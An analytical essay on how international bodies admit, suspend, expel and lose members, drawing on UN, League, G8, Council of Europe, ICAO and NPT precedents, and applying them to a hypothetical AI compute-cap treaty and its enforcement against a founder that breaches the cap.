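If the Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted members by a two-thirds vote, 32 governments could admit India and 17 could block it. Press reports name far fewer opponents than that, so India might well succeed, though some governments that are now quiet might vote against it.

Admitting states by majority vote is risky because the majority can override a member the group needs. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, admitted Palestine in October 2011 by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. The United States, which paid 22% of the budget, immediately stopped contributing because its own laws required it to, and left the organisation at the end of 2018. If an AI group voted to admit Taiwan, China might also stop paying and leave, and the group would lose access to Chinese data centres as well as money.

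Automatic admission requires no vote. For example, any UN member can join the ILO by formally accepting the obligations in its constitution, while other states need a two-thirds vote. This works well for general membership, where adding a country causes few problems. A seat on a small governing body is much more valuable and brings access to secrets, so the founders would want stricter conditions and someone to verify that states meet them.

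Automatic admission would not have helped India either if the Nuclear Suppliers Group had applied its criteria literally. The NPT recognises only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so India would have to give up its weapons to join the treaty. A fixed test stops members from inventing new objections, but it does not help an applicant that the founders wrote the test to exclude.

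An AI group could combine the two methods. Inspectors would certify that an applicant met published conditions, and the applicant would take its seat 90 days later unless two-thirds of the members objected. In a group of seven, five would have to object, so a single rival couldn't keep the applicant out. But a member with a strong objection might leave, as the United States left UNESCO.

### Why the UN can't expel its strongest members

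The UN Charter has separate rules for suspension and expulsion. Under Article 5, the General Assembly can suspend a member's rights if the Security Council has taken preventive or enforcement action against it. Under Article 6, the Assembly can expel a member that has "persistently violated" the Charter's principles. Both require a Council recommendation and then a two-thirds Assembly vote.

A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a recommendation to suspend or expel itself or another state. Suspension under Article 5 of the UN Charter also requires earlier preventive or enforcement action by the Council, which a permanent member can veto too. In October 1974, ten of the Council's 15 members voted to recommend expelling South Africa over apartheid, but Britain, France and the United States vetoed the proposal. The UN has never suspended a member under Article 5 or expelled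 one under Article 6.

In November 1974 the Assembly instead barred South Africa's delegation from taking part in its work, after rejecting the delegates' credentials. South Africa did not return to its seat until 1994. The Assembly can do this without the Security Council, but the legal basis was doubtful, since checking credentials normally means checking whether the right government sent the delegates.

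Article 19 of the UN Charter takes away a state's General Assembly vote if it owes two years' contributions. The penalty is meant to be automatic and needs no Security Council recommendation, but in 1964 it still depended on members being willing to enforce it against a superpower. The Soviet Union should have lost its vote that year because it had refused to pay for peacekeeping operations it opposed. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly conducted almost its whole session without formal votes, and in 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the penalty.

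### Can the accused be made to abstain?

Requiring an accused member to abstain is less drastic than suspending it. Article 27(3) of the Charter imposes this duty only in votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute. Members have avoided it by calling a matter a "situation" instead of a dispute, or by denying that they are parties to the dispute.

The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes, but they have rarely complied. Argentina did so in 1960, when it did not vote on its own complaint that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from its territory. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. Norway argued that Russia, as a party, should have abstained in the spirit of the Charter, but the veto stood.

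ICAO's founding treaty has a broader rule that no Council member may vote on a dispute to which it is a party, whatever remedy the Council is considering. An AI group could extend this rule to any member that inspectors have named in a case, so that members wouldn't have to argue over who was a party. It would also need to apply the rule to earlier votes, such as whether to approve the inspection, because otherwise the accused member could vote against collecting the evidence.

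### Four removals

Governments have removed or excluded Moscow from international bodies several times, under very different procedures.

| Case | Who decided | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, League of Nations, 1939 | League Council | Consent of all the other members represented on the Council | Expulsion, and the war in Finland continued |
| Russia, G8, 2014 | The other seven leaders | No written rule | The seven met without Russia, which kept Crimea |
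| Russia, Council of Europe, 2022 | Committee of Ministers | Two-thirds of votes cast and a majority of all members | Suspension, then expulsion within three weeks |
| Russia, ICAO Council, 2022 | All ICAO members | Majority in a secret ballot | Loss of the seat but not of membership |

The Soviet Union, a permanent member of the League of Nations Council since 1934, invaded Finland on 30 November 1939. Finland appealed to the League, and the Council expelled the Soviet Union from the League on 14 December. The League's Covenant required the agreement of every other state represented on the Council, so the Soviet Union could not veto its own expulsion. Only seven members voted in favour, while several others, including China and Finland, abstained. The expulsion therefore depended on not counting abstentions as objections, and some lawyers have questioned its validity. The Soviet Union kept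 fighting until March 1940, when Finland gave up territory to end the war.

The G8 was an informal forum with no charter, which made it easy to exclude a member. Russia announced the annexation of Crimea on 18 March 2014. Six days later the other seven leaders met in The Hague, cancelled their attendance at a summit in Sochi and suspended their participation in the G8. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, replied that nobody could be expelled from an informal club. The seven were able to continue as the G7 because the forum had no inspectors in Russia and none of its decisions needed Russia's cooperation to take effect.

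The Council of Europe, which promotes human rights and democracy, removed Russia in two stages. Its Committee of Ministers suspended Russia's rights of representation on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. On 15 March Russia announced its withdrawal, which would have taken effect at the end of the year, but the committee ended its membership the next day. Russia could not vote on its expulsion because it was already suspended.

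Russia's removal meant that people there could not take their government to the European Court of Human Rights over anything it did after 16 September 2022. Milder penalties had caused problems too. In 2014 the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights over the annexation of Crimea. Russia stopped paying its contributions in 2017, and the Assembly restored the rights in 2019, although Russia still held Crimea.

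In October 2022 Russia stood for re-election to the ICAO Council in the category for states of chief importance in air transport. It received 80 votes and needed 86, so it lost its seat. ICAO didn't have to find Russia guilty of anything, and Russia remained a member, with a vote in the Assembly and all its obligations under the aviation treaty.

For an AI group, the ICAO case is probably the most useful of the four. A state could lose its say over the rules while inspectors kept access to its data centres. But members could vote a state out this way only if seats had fixed terms, and the United States and China would probably insist on permanent seats.

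### Leaving by choice

Members can't always stop a state from leaving. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council and explain its reasons, but nobody has to approve them.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspected sites. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and claimed that it had to wait only one more day because it had already served the rest of the notice period. Other governments disputed this reasoning, and the parties to the treaty have never formally agreed on North Korea's status.

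North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it return to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which it has not done. The treaty's three-month notice period for withdrawal gave the other parties time to protest, but the NPT did not require North Korea to give up its reactor or nuclear material before leaving.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to close this gap. It copies the NPT's wording on extraordinary events but requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The departing state must give up its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI. After it leaves, other countries may still use force against its AI facilities if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

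These duties would be hard to enforce against a founder. The draft allows the departing state to move its hardware only to a place approved by the Executive Council, but a founder would still sit on that council, which acts by consensus. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, it could refuse every proposed location for its chips. The withdrawal article does not suspend its council vote during the year.

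### A founder exceeds the cap

Suppose an AI group consists of the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan, South Korea and India, and caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. An American company performs 1.8 × 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers but declares 9 × 10^23, because it counts each operation as half of a 16-bit one. The MIRI draft counts the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total number of operations, so under its definition the run exceeds the cap by 80%.

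Under the draft's dispute article, any party can raise the matter. The US would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that didn't settle it, the complaining state could take the case to the council, which has no deadline for a ruling. Even in five days, a cluster of 10,000 H100s working at 40% of its peak speed could perform about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, so inspectors would need to first pause any ongoing run and then wait for an explanation.

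If the council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyber operations to military strikes. The list isn't exhaustive, but it omits the most obvious remedy, deleting the new model or locking it away. The draft has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. The 15-seat version published by If Anyone Builds It has none either, but its council needs only a majority to find a violation, so the accused state could be outvoted.

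Suppose the seven members vote on whether to suspend the US vote for a year and lock the model. A two-thirds majority of seven is five votes. The last two columns assume that the US votes no whenever it can and that each of the other six decides independently.

| Rule | Votes needed | Who can stop the penalty | Chance it passes if each of the six is 90% likely to support it | Chance if each is 70% likely |
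|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 7 of 7 | The US alone | 0% | 0% |
| Unanimity without the accused | 6 of 6 | Any one other member | 53% | 12% |
| Two-thirds, accused votes | 5 of 7 | The US and two others | 89% | 42% |
| Two-thirds, accused abstains | 4 of 6 | Any three others | 98% | 74% |

Under unanimity, the inspectors' finding is all the group can produce. Other governments could still respond individually, for example by withholding chipmaking equipment.

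If every member except the accused must agree, the US needs only one ally's vote to block a decision against it. Japan, South Korea and the UK all depend on the US for defence, so their votes wouldn't really be independent and the chances in the table are probably too high. China might also protect the US if China had a similar breach to hide, because a conviction would set a precedent. If inspectors have accused two members, neither should vote on the other's case.

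A two-thirds vote allows a penalty even if one or two allies refuse. It also makes an unfair penalty easier, since five rivals could punish a company for an honest mistake about 8-bit arithmetic. Members could reduce that risk by voting only on the penalty and leaving the compute count to inspectors, with an appeal to technical experts from countries outside the dispute.

None of these rules works well for the MIRI draft's council of two. Unanimity lets the accused state block any decision, and so does a two-thirds vote, because two-thirds of two members means both. If the accused must abstain, its main rival decides the case alone. A deadlock could also lead to protective action by China, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence.

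### Would the group survive?

The group would probably enforce its rules against France if France were accused of a breach. France hosts a small part of the world's compute and relies on imported chips, so the other members could make France worse off if it left. They could suspend France's vote, lock the model, and restore the vote after a year without another breach.

The United States hosts about 72% of world compute. If it left the group because of the penalty, the other six members would have at most 28%, and they would be restricting their own companies while American ones trained models without limits. China would then have little reason to stay. If China were the accused state and left, the group would keep most of the world's compute, but the US government would face a competitor not bound by the cap and would probably abandon the cap too.

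American and Chinese leaders would know this when they decided whether to obey, so a threat to expel either country would not be very convincing. A smaller penalty might work better because the accused country could accept it and stay. For example, the group could subtract the excess from the cap on the company's next run. The company exceeded the cap by 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so its next run could use only 2 × 10^23. If the founders had written this penalty into the agreement, no member would have to vote for it, though the US government would still have to make the company comply.

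A deduction wouldn't undo the advantage if the company kept using the model, so locking the model matters more than the size of the penalty. The US might agree to lock it if the breach was accidental and the model was only slightly better than permitted ones. If the model seemed likely to give the US a decisive military advantage, the government might prefer to keep it and leave the group, and no voting rule would enable the remaining members to take it away.
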